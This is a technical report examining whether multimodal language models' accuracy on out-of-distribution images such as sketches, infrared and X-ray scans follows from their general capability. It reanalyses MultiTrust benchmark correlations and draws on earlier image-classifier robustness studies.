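# Does performance on out-of-distribution images follow from general multimodal capability?

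## Unusual images, general capability and what a correlation between them would mean

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Researchers call it an MLLM, an LMM or a VLM. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, most of them presumably ordinary photographs, but people also give them X-rays, pencil sketches, thermal pictures and aerial views. An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its style, sensor, quality or content is rare or absent in the training data. A model's OOD score is its accuracy on such images.

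MultiTrust, a 2024 benchmark study, reported that OOD scores on sensor images were "approximately correlated" with general capabilities, including perception and instruction following. It added that improving these scores would require work on such images directly. The two claims are in slight tension, because direct work would be unnecessary if OOD performance followed from general capability.

### From an infrared image to an answer

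One example is an infrared image of a street at night. Brightness represents heat, so pedestrians appear as pale shapes without colour or facial detail. The question is "How many people are there?" and the right answer is 4.

*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical model as a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the image into numerical features. In the patch-based design explained in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), the encoder cuts the image into small squares. If each square is 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. The encoder converts each square into a vector and then runs the sequence through layers of self-attention, where every vector takes in information from the others. The encoder can therefore represent a bright oval in one square and a bright column in the square below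 as features of one person. The final vectors are called visual tokens.

The connector is a trained layer that maps the visual tokens into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model receives them together with the words of the question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$p(w \mid V, T) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, V, T)$$

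Here *V* is the set of visual tokens, *T* is the question, *w* is the answer, *L* is the answer's length in tokens, and *w*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the answer the model has already generated.

An error can occur at any stage. The encoder may produce nearly the same features for a warm car bonnet as for a crouching person. The connector may pass the difference on in a form that the language model cannot use, or the language model may default to a count that is common for street scenes. Each of these faults can produce the same wrong "3", so a benchmark score alone cannot show which one occurred.

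Performance on unusual images also depends on training, which Fu, Zhang and colleagues divide into three stages. Pre-training on image-caption pairs aligns image features with text, instruction tuning on questions and answers teaches the model to do what a user asks, and alignment tuning uses preferred and rejected responses. Infrared pictures may be present in one stage and missing from the next. A model can become very good at answering in the requested form without being trained on any thermal images.

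### What counts as out-of-distribution

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Write *X* for the input and *Y* for the correct answer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines test data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of *X* and *Y* differs from the one in training, and defines covariate shift as the case in which only the inputs change:

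$$P_{train}(X) \neq P_{test}(X), \qquad P_{train}(Y \mid X) = P_{test}(Y \mid X)$$

The objects are the same but look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The infrared street image is a stronger version of this, since it still shows pedestrians and the correct count is still 4.

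*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that did not occur in training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* instead uses the term for a changed relation between input and answer. The first definition is more useful for image tests. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) show how to test semantic shift separately from covariate shift. They used classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and tested semantic shift with categories outside those classes. For covariate shift they used ImageNet-C, which consists of artificially corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

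The line between the two kinds of shift is not always clear. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that snow is background in one dataset and a label in another, and it grades shift by level instead of sorting images into in-distribution and out-of-distribution. In medicine, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts imaging view, image quality and acquisition protocol as covariates but treats imaging modality separately. A chest X-ray with the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" may well involve both kinds of shift for a model trained on holiday photographs.

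A further problem is that outsiders usually cannot check which images a multimodal model was trained on. Anyone can inspect ImageNet, but most developers of leading multimodal models do not publish their training data. These models learn from millions or billions of image-text pairs scraped from the web, as Vo notes, and the web has plenty of cartoons, X-rays and satellite pictures. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised the same difficulty about test questions in *MME*. Because training sets are no longer uniform, nobody can guarantee that a public test is new to every model. Calling images "out-of-distribution" therefore usually means presuming that their kind is rare in the training data, and benchmarks such as OODBench use their own working definitions. A high score on sketches may mean that the model generalises from photographs, but it could just as easily mean that the training data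 included many sketches.

The images in these tests fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What differs from an ordinary photograph | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | Pencil sketch, cartoon, oil painting | Texture, colour, outline | Covariate |
| Sensors and viewpoints | Infrared, X-ray, aerial view | The quantity recorded, or the position of the camera | Covariate; in medicine often semantic too |
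| Degraded pictures | Blur, noise, heavy compression | Image quality | Covariate |
| Familiar objects in odd forms or settings | A chair shaped like a hand, a boat in a living room | Shape or surroundings | Mostly covariate, with disputed cases |

There is no reason to expect the same answer for all four. Cartoons are much more common online than thermal street scenes, so a result for stylised images may not carry over to sensor images.

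### Measuring perception and instruction following

General capability is what broad benchmarks of ordinary multimodal tasks measure, usually as an average or a rank. MultiTrust names two parts of it, perception and instruction following. Perception is recognising what an image shows, such as objects, attributes, counts, text and positions. Instruction following is doing what the prompt asks, including giving the answer in the requested form.

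*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,217 multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities. For one question, "How many apples are there in the image?", the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The evaluators ask the model this question four times, rotating the options each time, and give credit only if every answer is right. In the worked example, the model picks the correct letter in three of the four rounds and gets no credit. The rule is meant to remove lucky guesses, since random guessing is right a quarter of the time in one round but only about 0.4% of the time in four independent rounds. OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, fell from 36.7% to 2.6% under this rule.

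MME asks pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. One item in its celebrity subtask, for example, asks whether the actor inside a red box has a particular name. Each subtask score adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions correct, so the maximum is 200 per subtask and 2,000 across the ten perception subtasks. Random guessing would score 75 per subtask on average (50 + 25), or 750 in all. The total can also reflect things other than visual ability. GPT-4V scored zero on celebrities and came tenth of 30 models on perception. The zero was probably due to refusals, since Liu and colleagues found that 74% of the MMBench questions GPT-4V declined were about recognising celebrities.

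MME and MMBench are old by the standards of the field but still used. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports MME scores, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports MMBench scores.

MM-IFEval-Pro is a current instruction-following benchmark with 1,279 test items in Chinese and English and an average of three constraints per item. One Chinese item pairs a picture of a crowded supermarket with an instruction to write a humorous social-media post about the rush in exactly four sentences of 5 to 20 characters each. A program checks the constraints. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, broke the four-sentence rule by replying with a single sentence, although the reply suited the picture well enough.

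A model may pass such a check without using the picture. In *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) removed the image from an item in MM-IFEval, an earlier benchmark. The task was to write a photographer's journal entry in a prescribed layout, and the model made up a photograph and still satisfied the textual constraints. The paper's own benchmark, VC-IFEval, has 300 items with constraints that depend on the image, and half of the score is based on whether the model's answer is better with the image than without it.

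Other tests give a single score for perceiving the image and following instructions. One item in *MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows a dog near a man with a guitar. It asks the model to answer as the dog, listing two objects it can see without moving its head, in bullet points and within 20 words. Three of the four models shown scored 8 out of 10. Of these, only GPT-4o lost points for a mistake about the scene, because it listed a car that the dog could not see. InternVL lost points for naming three objects, and XComposer2 for leaving out the bullets.

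Early models' scores on tests meant to measure how well they see depended heavily on the format of their replies. On MMBench, simple matching could extract a choice from only 64.8% of VisualGLM-6B's replies, and the model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 63.1% once GPT-4 interpreted the rest. Liu and colleagues concluded that instruction following and multimodal understanding are "not necessarily correlated", citing OpenFlamingo v2, which kept to the format in over 99% of cases but got almost everything wrong.

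Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B on instruction constraints and raised its MM-IFEval-Pro score from 64.6% to 87.6%, while its average over nine general benchmarks went from 63.7 to 63.4. The same average rose by 0.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Xiao and colleagues argue that better-formed answers let evaluators measure the underlying ability more faithfully, but the small changes in these averages suggest that poor form had hidden little of that ability. They also suggest that a model can improve a lot at following instructions while its perception hardly changes.

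A general benchmark may also include some of the unusual images on which its score is meant to predict performance. MMBench has questions about whether a picture is a photograph, a painting or a CT scan, and others about blur and brightness. Questions about artworks account for 200 of MME's 2,000 perception points. Identifying an image as a CT scan is much easier than interpreting the scan, so the overlap is probably small, but it raises any correlation.

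### Correlation, scores and drops

A correlation coefficient condenses the relation between two lists of numbers into a value from −1 to 1. In this case each model contributes one pair: its general capability score *x* and its OOD score *y*. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

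The bars denote means. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it measures only whether the two lists put the models in the same order. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* the number of models. When one of the lists is a benchmark's scores and the other a general capability score, the rank correlation is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

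Neither coefficient shows how high the scores are. As an example, four invented models each answer the same questions about ordinary photographs, which are in-distribution (ID), and about matched sketches and infrared pictures, which are out-of-distribution (OOD). The robustness drop is the ID score minus the OOD score.

| Model | General capability | Photographs | Sketches | Drop | Infrared | Drop |
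|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

For sketches, capability and OOD scores both deviate from their means by −15, −5, 5 and 15. The numerator and denominator of Pearson's formula are both 500, so *r* = 1. For infrared, the OOD deviations are half as large, the numerator and denominator are both 250, and *r* is again 1. The Spearman correlation is also 1 in both columns. Yet every model loses 30 points on sketches, and the best model loses the most on infrared.

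If D had scored 85 on sketches instead of 60, the order would be unchanged and Spearman correlation would stay at 1, while Pearson correlation would fall to 0.94. Correlations from small samples are also less reliable. Two rankings of four models will match exactly by chance once in 24 times, and swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman correlation by 0.2 with four models but only about 0.001 with 21. The choice of models matters at least as much, because a few very weak ones can produce a high correlation even if the strong ones are in no particular order.

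Drops in accuracy can also mislead. Models A and D both lose 30 points on sketches, but D's error rate quadruples, from 10% to 40%, while A's less than doubles, from 40% to 70%. A drop also means little if the infrared scenes contain twelve people and the photographs contain three, because the two sets of questions have to be equally hard apart from the shift.

### Three claims and the evidence each would need

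"OOD performance goes with capability" can mean at least three things.

The ranking claim is that models with higher general capability also rank higher on OOD images. To support it, researchers need a reasonably large and varied set of models, the same OOD questions for all of them, and a capability score from separate tests. A high correlation between that score and OOD performance is then direct evidence for the claim. Ideally, researchers would also report an uncertainty interval and check that the correlation holds among the more capable models. Several models from one developer are not fully independent cases, because they may share an encoder and much of their training data.

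The drop claim is that better models lose less when the image changes. In the invented table, the ranking claim holds perfectly but the drop claim fails, because the drop is constant for sketches and grows with capability for infrared. OOD scores of 30, 45, 60 and 75 would have supported the drop claim, with drops shrinking from 30 to 15. Testing the claim requires measuring each model's drop on matched images, such as the same street through an ordinary and an infrared camera or a photograph before and after blurring, and comparing that drop with the model's capability. A weak model that is already near chance on photographs cannot drop far, so it will look robust. Work on image classifiers adds a stricter measure, effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD score exceeds the score expected from its ID score, given the trend across other models.

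The sufficiency claim is that raising general capability is enough to make OOD performance good. Judging this requires a standard independent of the correlation, such as a radiologist's accuracy on X-rays or the counting accuracy a safety system needs on infrared images. The claim is also causal, and comparing finished models cannot settle it because the more capable ones may also have trained on more unusual images. The most direct evidence would come from improving a model on ordinary tasks while keeping, say, infrared images out of every training stage, then measuring whether its infrared accuracy reaches the standard. A second run that adds infrared images would show how much training on them contributes beyond that. When training data is undisclosed, outsiders can run such experiments only on models they train or fine-tune themselves, and even those usually include an encoder whose earlier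 training data they cannot inspect.

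## The 21-model comparison in which the claim was made

The claim about general capabilities comes from *MultiTrust* (2024), a benchmark that Yichi Zhang, Yao Huang and colleagues built to measure how trustworthy multimodal models are. Its 32 tasks cover truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Only two test how models interpret unusual images, and the claim concerns one of these, the task on sensor images.

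The 21 models date from 2023 and the first months of 2024. Four are proprietary (GPT-4V, Claude 3, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Qwen-VL-Plus). The other 17 are open and range from early systems such as MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP to LLaVA-NeXT and InternLM-XC2. All are now several generations old, so the comparison is evidence about early multimodal models.

### Captions for sketches, questions about scans

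The stylised task uses 600 pictures from COCO-O, which shows everyday objects in six unusual styles, such as sketches, cartoons and tattoos. The model captions each picture, and its score is the percentage of captions judged correct. The 21 models average 88.4%, and their scores differ only slightly.

Some of those differences are probably chance. For a model that gets 88.4% of 600 captions right, the standard error is

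$$\sqrt{\frac{0.884 \times 0.116}{600}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.6 points either way. (Comparisons between models are a little more precise than this, because every model captions the same pictures.) There is also some variation between runs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the benchmark under the name MultiTrust-X and reported 92.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model. The 2024 figure for the same model was 89.7%. A difference of 14 captions is small, but it matters when most of the models are this close together.

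The sensor task uses 1,041 questions from an earlier benchmark, BenchLMM, about infrared, X-ray, MRI, CT, aerial and driving images. Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4 grades the answers. The average score is 47.2 out of 100, and scores range from 30.3 to 57.7.

The sketch and sensor-image tasks differ in more than their images, so these results don't establish that sensor images are far harder for the models. A model writing a caption can choose what to mention, whereas answering a question about a CT scan requires something specific and may take medical knowledge that most people lack. Performance also varied by task on less unusual images. Zhang and colleagues found that most models exceeded 80% at judging whether objects were present and what kind of scene an image showed, while accuracy at locating things in the image was 32% for InternLM-XC2 and 8% for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

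Neither task includes matched ordinary photographs, so the comparison cannot test the drop claim. It is relevant only to the ranking claim and, to a lesser degree, to sufficiency. The top score of 57.7 suggests that the most capable models of early 2024 had a lot of room to improve on sensor images, but it doesn't show that they needed training on such images to improve.

### What the reported 0.60 measures

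*MultiTrust* calls sensor scores "approximately correlated" with general capabilities but gives no coefficient for that relation. The correlation of 0.60 it reports elsewhere is between the models' ranking on overall trustworthiness and their ranking on MMBench and MME.

Performance on infrared images has little effect on a model's overall trustworthiness score. In the 2025 version, that score is the plain average of ten sub-scores, one of which covers OOD robustness. The sensor questions are one of three tasks within that sub-score. If the three count equally, the sensor questions make up about 3% of the total. The correlation between sensor scores and capability could therefore be almost anything without much changing the correlation between overall scores and capability.

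Refusals also make the 0.60 correlation harder to interpret. GPT-4V probably refused to answer MME's celebrity questions, which lowered its capability ranking. But one task in the trustworthiness benchmark rewards models for declining to disclose personal information about celebrities. A cautious model can therefore lose marks for capability and gain them for trustworthiness, which lowers the correlation for reasons unrelated to how well the model sees.

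Correlating each model's sensor score with its MMBench or MME score would fill the gap directly. *MultiTrust* doesn't list those general scores for each model, so its tables alone aren't enough to calculate the correlation coefficient.

The paper's per-model tables allow an indirect check. If OOD performance largely follows from general capability, models that do well on one kind of unusual image should tend to do well on another. Across the 21 models, the Pearson correlation between the stylised and sensor averages is about 0.35. Within the sensor task, the correlation between aerial and driving scores is about −0.23. Both coefficients were calculated from the tables for this report, not taken from the paper.

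The negative value is the more surprising of the two, since both columns contribute to the same average. Driving images are perhaps the least unusual of the six categories, because road pictures taken from cars are presumably common on the web, whereas an aerial view changes the apparent shape of nearly everything in it. A single "sensor" average may therefore combine largely unrelated abilities, at least in these models.

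### How much 21 models can show

Correlations from 21 models are imprecise, and the usual way to express this is Fisher's transformation. It converts *r* to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of models *n*:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For *r* = 0.35, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1.35/0.65 = 2.08, so *z* = 0.365. With *n* = 21 the standard error is 1/√18 = 0.236, and 1.96 standard errors come to 0.462. The interval on the *z* scale runs from 0.365 − 0.462 = −0.097 to 0.365 + 0.462 = 0.827. Converting the two ends back with

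$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

gives −0.10 and 0.68.

| Quantities compared across 21 models | *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised average and sensor average | 0.35 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Aerial score and driving score | −0.23 | −0.60 to 0.22 |
| Trustworthiness ranking and MMBench/MME ranking | 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.82 |

The data are compatible with both no relation and quite a strong one between stylised and sensor scores. With 21 models, any coefficient between −0.43 and 0.43 has an interval that includes zero. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.35 from zero by this standard would take about 32 models. The interval for the negative correlation between aerial and driving scores also includes zero, so the data don't show that models good at one are bad at the other. They are evidence against a strong positive relation between the two, since the upper end of the interval is only 0.22.

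The interval for 0.60 excludes zero, but Fisher's formula works best for Pearson correlations of roughly normal data, and it makes the interval slightly too narrow for rankings. It also assumes that the 21 models are independent, which they are not. Six belong to the LLaVA line (LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-RLHF, ShareGPT4V, LVIS-Instruct4V and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5), and MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl, InternLM-XComposer and Qwen-VL each appear twice. Counting each family once leaves 12, and using that as *n* would widen the interval around 0.60 to between 0.04 and 0.87. This is pessimistic, because models in one family can still differ a good deal, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

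Noise in the scores also matters. Random error in either list pulls a correlation towards zero:

$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here *R* is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences. If half of the variation in stylised scores were chance and the sensor scores contained no error, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.50 × √0.5 = 0.35. The actual value of *R* is unknown, but most models score close together on the stylised task, so 0.35 probably understates the true correlation.

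### Refusals, graders and the aerial scores

Some models refused the X-ray questions, so their averages cover fewer categories than those of the other models, which can change the ranking. For example, a model that scores 50 in five categories and would have scored 20 on X-rays averages 45 if it answers everything and 50 if it refuses the X-rays. That five-point difference is nearly a fifth of the gap between the best and worst models on this task. Refusing could also lower a model's average if it was better at X-rays than at the other categories. A fair comparison would use only the categories that every model answered, or report refusals separately.

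*MultiTrust*'s clear improvement to the measurement was in grading. Free-form answers are hard to grade because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. If the reference answer to the infrared question is "4", a reply that mentions "four pedestrians near the crossing" deserves full marks, but a careless grader may not give them. Scores from the original BenchLMM prompt, used with GPT-3.5, had a correlation of 0.622 with human ratings. A new prompt used with GPT-4 raised the correlation to 0.912. The prompt and the grading model both changed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

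GPT-4's correlation of 0.912 with human ratings is good enough for most purposes here, since random grading errors largely cancel out over 1,041 questions. Systematic errors would not cancel. If GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to short, confident answers, for example, models that write that way will benefit on every question. The high correlation, measured on a sample of answers, makes a large bias of this kind less likely, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 grades all 21 models alike.

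The aerial scores look odd even with the better grader, with some models near 15 and others above 70. Aerial images are one of six categories in the sensor average, so a 55-point gap moves that average by about 9 points (55/6), a third of the distance between the best model and the worst. A good part of the sensor ranking may therefore depend on whatever separates the models on aerial images.

The low-scoring models may have done poorly because they didn't answer in the expected form, perhaps describing the scene when the question called for a single word or number. This is plausible, since early models' MMBench scores also depended heavily on the form of their replies, but nobody appears to have tested it. Another possible explanation is that only some developers trained on satellite pictures. Reading a few dozen of the low-scoring replies would help much in distinguishing between the two.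 If the form of the answers was responsible, the link between sensor scores and general capability would partly reflect instruction following, and would be weaker evidence about perception.

### MultiTrust-X and a substitute for the missing coefficient

MultiTrust-X keeps the original 21 models and adds nine newer ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2. Its OOD sub-score combines the stylised and sensor tasks with a third, in which models judge the sentiment of a text paired with a related or unrelated image. Zhang and colleagues discuss the OOD results only briefly and call the differences between models "insignificant".

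Across the 30 models, the Pearson correlation between general capability, measured with MME and MMBench scores, and overall trustworthiness is 0.69 (by the same formula, the 95% interval is about 0.44 to 0.84). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a moderate relation, in which general capability contributes to trustworthy behaviour but doesn't fully determine it. Advanced open models had matched or even passed GPT-4V and Claude 3 on general perception and reasoning but were still well behind on trustworthiness. Qwen2-VL-Chat, for example, averages 63.28 against 78.28 for GPT-4V.

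Much of this gap comes from areas other than unusual images. Qwen2-VL-Chat does worst on privacy leakage, at 32.92, while its OOD sub-score of 78.97 is slightly above the 78.38 of the proprietary Gemini 1.0 Pro. Like the earlier 0.60, the 0.69 therefore cannot be treated as a correlation between capability and OOD scores.

The 2025 leaderboard offers a rough substitute for MMBench and MME, because another of its ten sub-scores covers perception and cognition, with tasks ranging from recognising objects to reasoning about space and time and answering factual questions. For the 16 lowest-ranked models, all open and all among the original 21, this sub-score correlates at about 0.71 with the 2024 sensor scores (95% interval 0.33 to 0.89) and about 0.65 with the 2024 stylised scores (0.23 to 0.87). These coefficients, like the others below, were recalculated from the published tables.

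This is the best available support for the original sentence, and "approximately correlated" seems a fair description of 0.71. But the substitute covers 16 of the 21 models and none of the proprietary ones. The perception score also comes from the same benchmark as the OOD scores, with similar instructions and scoring, so a model that handles the format badly may lose points on both. A separate capability test would probably give a somewhat lower correlation. If general capability were all that connected the stylised and sensor tasks, their correlation would be about 0.71 × 0.65 = 0.46, which is not far from the 0.35 found across the 21 models.

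The leaderboard's own OOD sub-score gives a similar picture, and it shows how much a single model can matter.

| Model | Perception and cognition | OOD sub-score |
|---|---|---|
| Otter | 41.97 | 57.82 |
| InstructBLIP | 46.32 | 74.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.06 | 74.12 |
| LVIS-Instruct4V | 54.81 | 64.16 |
| InternVL-Chat | 58.82 | 71.68 |
| InternLM-XC2 | 61.80 | 75.36 |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.18 | 75.39 |
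| Qwen2-VL-Chat | 68.74 | 78.97 |

Over the same 16 models, the two sub-scores correlate at 0.62. Without Otter, an early model that is last on both, the correlation falls to 0.45 and its interval includes zero. Adding six stronger models to the 16 (GLM-4v-9B, Qwen-VL-Plus, Qwen2-VL-Chat, InternVL2-8B, Hunyuan-V and Gemini 1.0 Pro) raises the correlation to 0.75, or 0.69 without Otter. The correlation is therefore fairly stable when the models cover a wide range of ability, but uncertain otherwise.

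The relationship is also not very steep. Across those 22 models, 10 more points on perception and cognition go with about 5 more on the OOD sub-score. The exceptions are large by comparison. InstructBLIP scores nearly 8 points below LLaVA-1.5-7B on perception and cognition but matches it on OOD tasks, while LVIS-Instruct4V, a LLaVA variant with a slightly higher perception score than LLaVA-1.5-7B, scores 10 points lower on OOD tasks. Given these gaps, "insignificant differences" seems too strong a description of the combined sub-score, even if it fits the captioning task well enough.

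### Changing one model at a time

Comparisons between finished models don't show whether capability causes the OOD scores. MultiTrust-X contains some evidence closer to an experiment, although Zhang and colleagues collected it for a different purpose. They applied various methods meant to make LLaVA-1.5-7B safer or more robust, and ran the benchmark again each time.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Perception and cognition | OOD sub-score | Overall trustworthiness |
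|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.06 | 74.12 | 48.45 |
| With the FARECLIP encoder | 45.56 | 63.92 | 50.24 |
| With the SimCLIP encoder | 45.29 | 64.54 | 50.06 |
| Trained on VLGuard | 47.95 | 75.54 | 67.40 |
| Trained on safety data with written reasoning | 44.69 | 66.71 | 65.25 |
| The same, plus 10,000 general examples | 54.45 | 65.38 | 66.29 |

FARECLIP and SimCLIP are vision encoders trained to resist adversarial attacks. Replacing the original encoder with either one lowers perception and cognition by almost 9 points and the OOD sub-score by about 10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss in perception to less detailed visual features, which could well explain the loss on unusual images too. General capability and OOD performance fall together here, as one would expect if they share an encoder.

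VLGuard is a set of safety examples, mostly refusals. After training on it, the model loses 6 points in perception and cognition, but its OOD sub-score rises by 1.4. The lower perception score may partly reflect a tendency to refuse, since the trained model often begins with an apology even when the question is harmless. The two scores can evidently move in opposite directions when training changes how a model answers but doesn't change its encoder.

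The last two rows are the most relevant to the sufficiency claim. In both versions, GPT-4o had rewritten the safety examples to include step-by-step reasoning, and the second version also received 10,000 general examples in the same style. The general examples brought perception and cognition scores back up by almost 10 points, to slightly above the original model's, but the OOD sub-score fell a further 1.3 points, to almost 9 below the original.

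General performance improved here and OOD performance did not, but this is weak evidence that general capability is not sufficient for good OOD performance. The general examples repaired damage from safety training rather than improving a model that was already good. One of the three OOD tasks is about the sentiment of a text, and a model that has learned to write out its reasoning might do worse on that task even if it recognises sketches and infrared images as well as before. Ruling this out would require separate scores for the sensor and stylised tasks.

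The table also shows that overall trustworthiness can be a misleading guide to OOD performance. Combining the safety data with written reasoning and the FARECLIP encoder raised the original model's average trustworthiness score from 48.45 to 69.66, the highest of any open model on the leaderboard, but lowered its OOD sub-score by more than 14 points, to 59.83.

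## What studies of image classifiers found

Most of the evidence on how ordinary accuracy relates to OOD accuracy predates MultiTrust and comes from image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The main studies, from 2020 to 2022, cover hundreds or thousands of models. A classifier's training set is usually known, its ID test uses held-out images from the same collection, and its OOD test uses the same labels. Researchers could therefore rank the models and also measure how much accuracy each one lost between the two tests, while MultiTrust's tasks don't allow the second measurement.

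### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line.

Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is hard to gain. The trends are clearly straighter on this scale than on linear axes.

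| Training and ID test images | OOD test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected equivalent | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected equivalent | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-rendered household objects | The same objects in altered light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
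| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 0.996 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.998, far above any correlation in the MultiTrust data. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved the model along the line but not off it.

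A few very weak models can make R² misleadingly high. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict OOD accuracy, includes a case where several models with accuracies below 40% produce a high R² even though the rank correlation is low. Miller and colleagues' wide range of models probably raises their R² values too, but outliers alone are unlikely to explain values above 0.99 across hundreds of models.

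Miller and colleagues also list exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides whose OOD images come from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue, so this is the study's closest case to a change of sensor. Adding random pixel noise to CIFAR-10 gave an R² of only 0.44. The trend was also less regular for wildlife photographs when the researchers divided the ID images differently.

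A simple model explains how a line can arise. Suppose images are points in *d* dimensions and the two classes are round clouds centred on *μ* and −*μ*, each with spread *σ*. A linear classifier with weights *θ* then has accuracy

$$acc_{ID} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

The shift multiplies the centres by *α*, moves them a distance *β* in a random direction *Δ*, and multiplies the spread by *γ*. Substituting the new values gives

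$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to *θ*, so the last term is close to zero and every linear classifier lies near one line with slope *α*/*γ*. The argument assumes that *Δ* is unrelated to the training data. A model trained on data that contains information about the shift can end up above the line. The argument also fails when the shift changes the shape of the clouds, which may be why pixel noise was an exception. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

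A perfect line does not establish the drop claim. Under the same formula with a slope of 0.7, models with ID accuracies of 70%, 90% and 99% have OOD accuracies of 64.3%, 81.5% and 94.8%. The drop grows from 5.7 to 8.5 points and then shrinks to 4.2, although the models' ranking stays the same.

### Effective robustness and the methods that failed to improve it

If OOD accuracy normally rises with ID accuracy, a new method can raise OOD accuracy just by making the model better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects by defining effective robustness:

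$$\rho(f) = acc_{OOD}(f) - \beta(acc_{ID}(f))$$

Here *β*(*x*) is the OOD accuracy that the trend across standard models predicts for a model with ID accuracy *x*. (It has nothing to do with the distance *β* above.)

Suppose, for example, that the trend on the probit scale is a line with slope 1 that lies 0.4 below the diagonal. A standard model on this line with 80% ID accuracy (0.84 on the probit scale) has 67% OOD accuracy (0.44). After retraining with a robustness method, the model gets 75% on ID images and 65% on OOD images. The line predicts 61% OOD accuracy for a model with 75% ID accuracy, so the retrained model has an effective robustness of 4 points. But its OOD accuracy has fallen from 67% to 65%, a change that Taori and colleagues call a relative robustness of −2 points. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

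Making a model worse can give it effective robustness. If the standard model in the example guessed at random among 1,000 classes half the time, its accuracy would fall to about 40% ID and 34% OOD. The line predicts 26% OOD accuracy at 40% ID accuracy, so the half-random model appears to have an effective robustness of about 8 points. Miller and colleagues point out the same effect.

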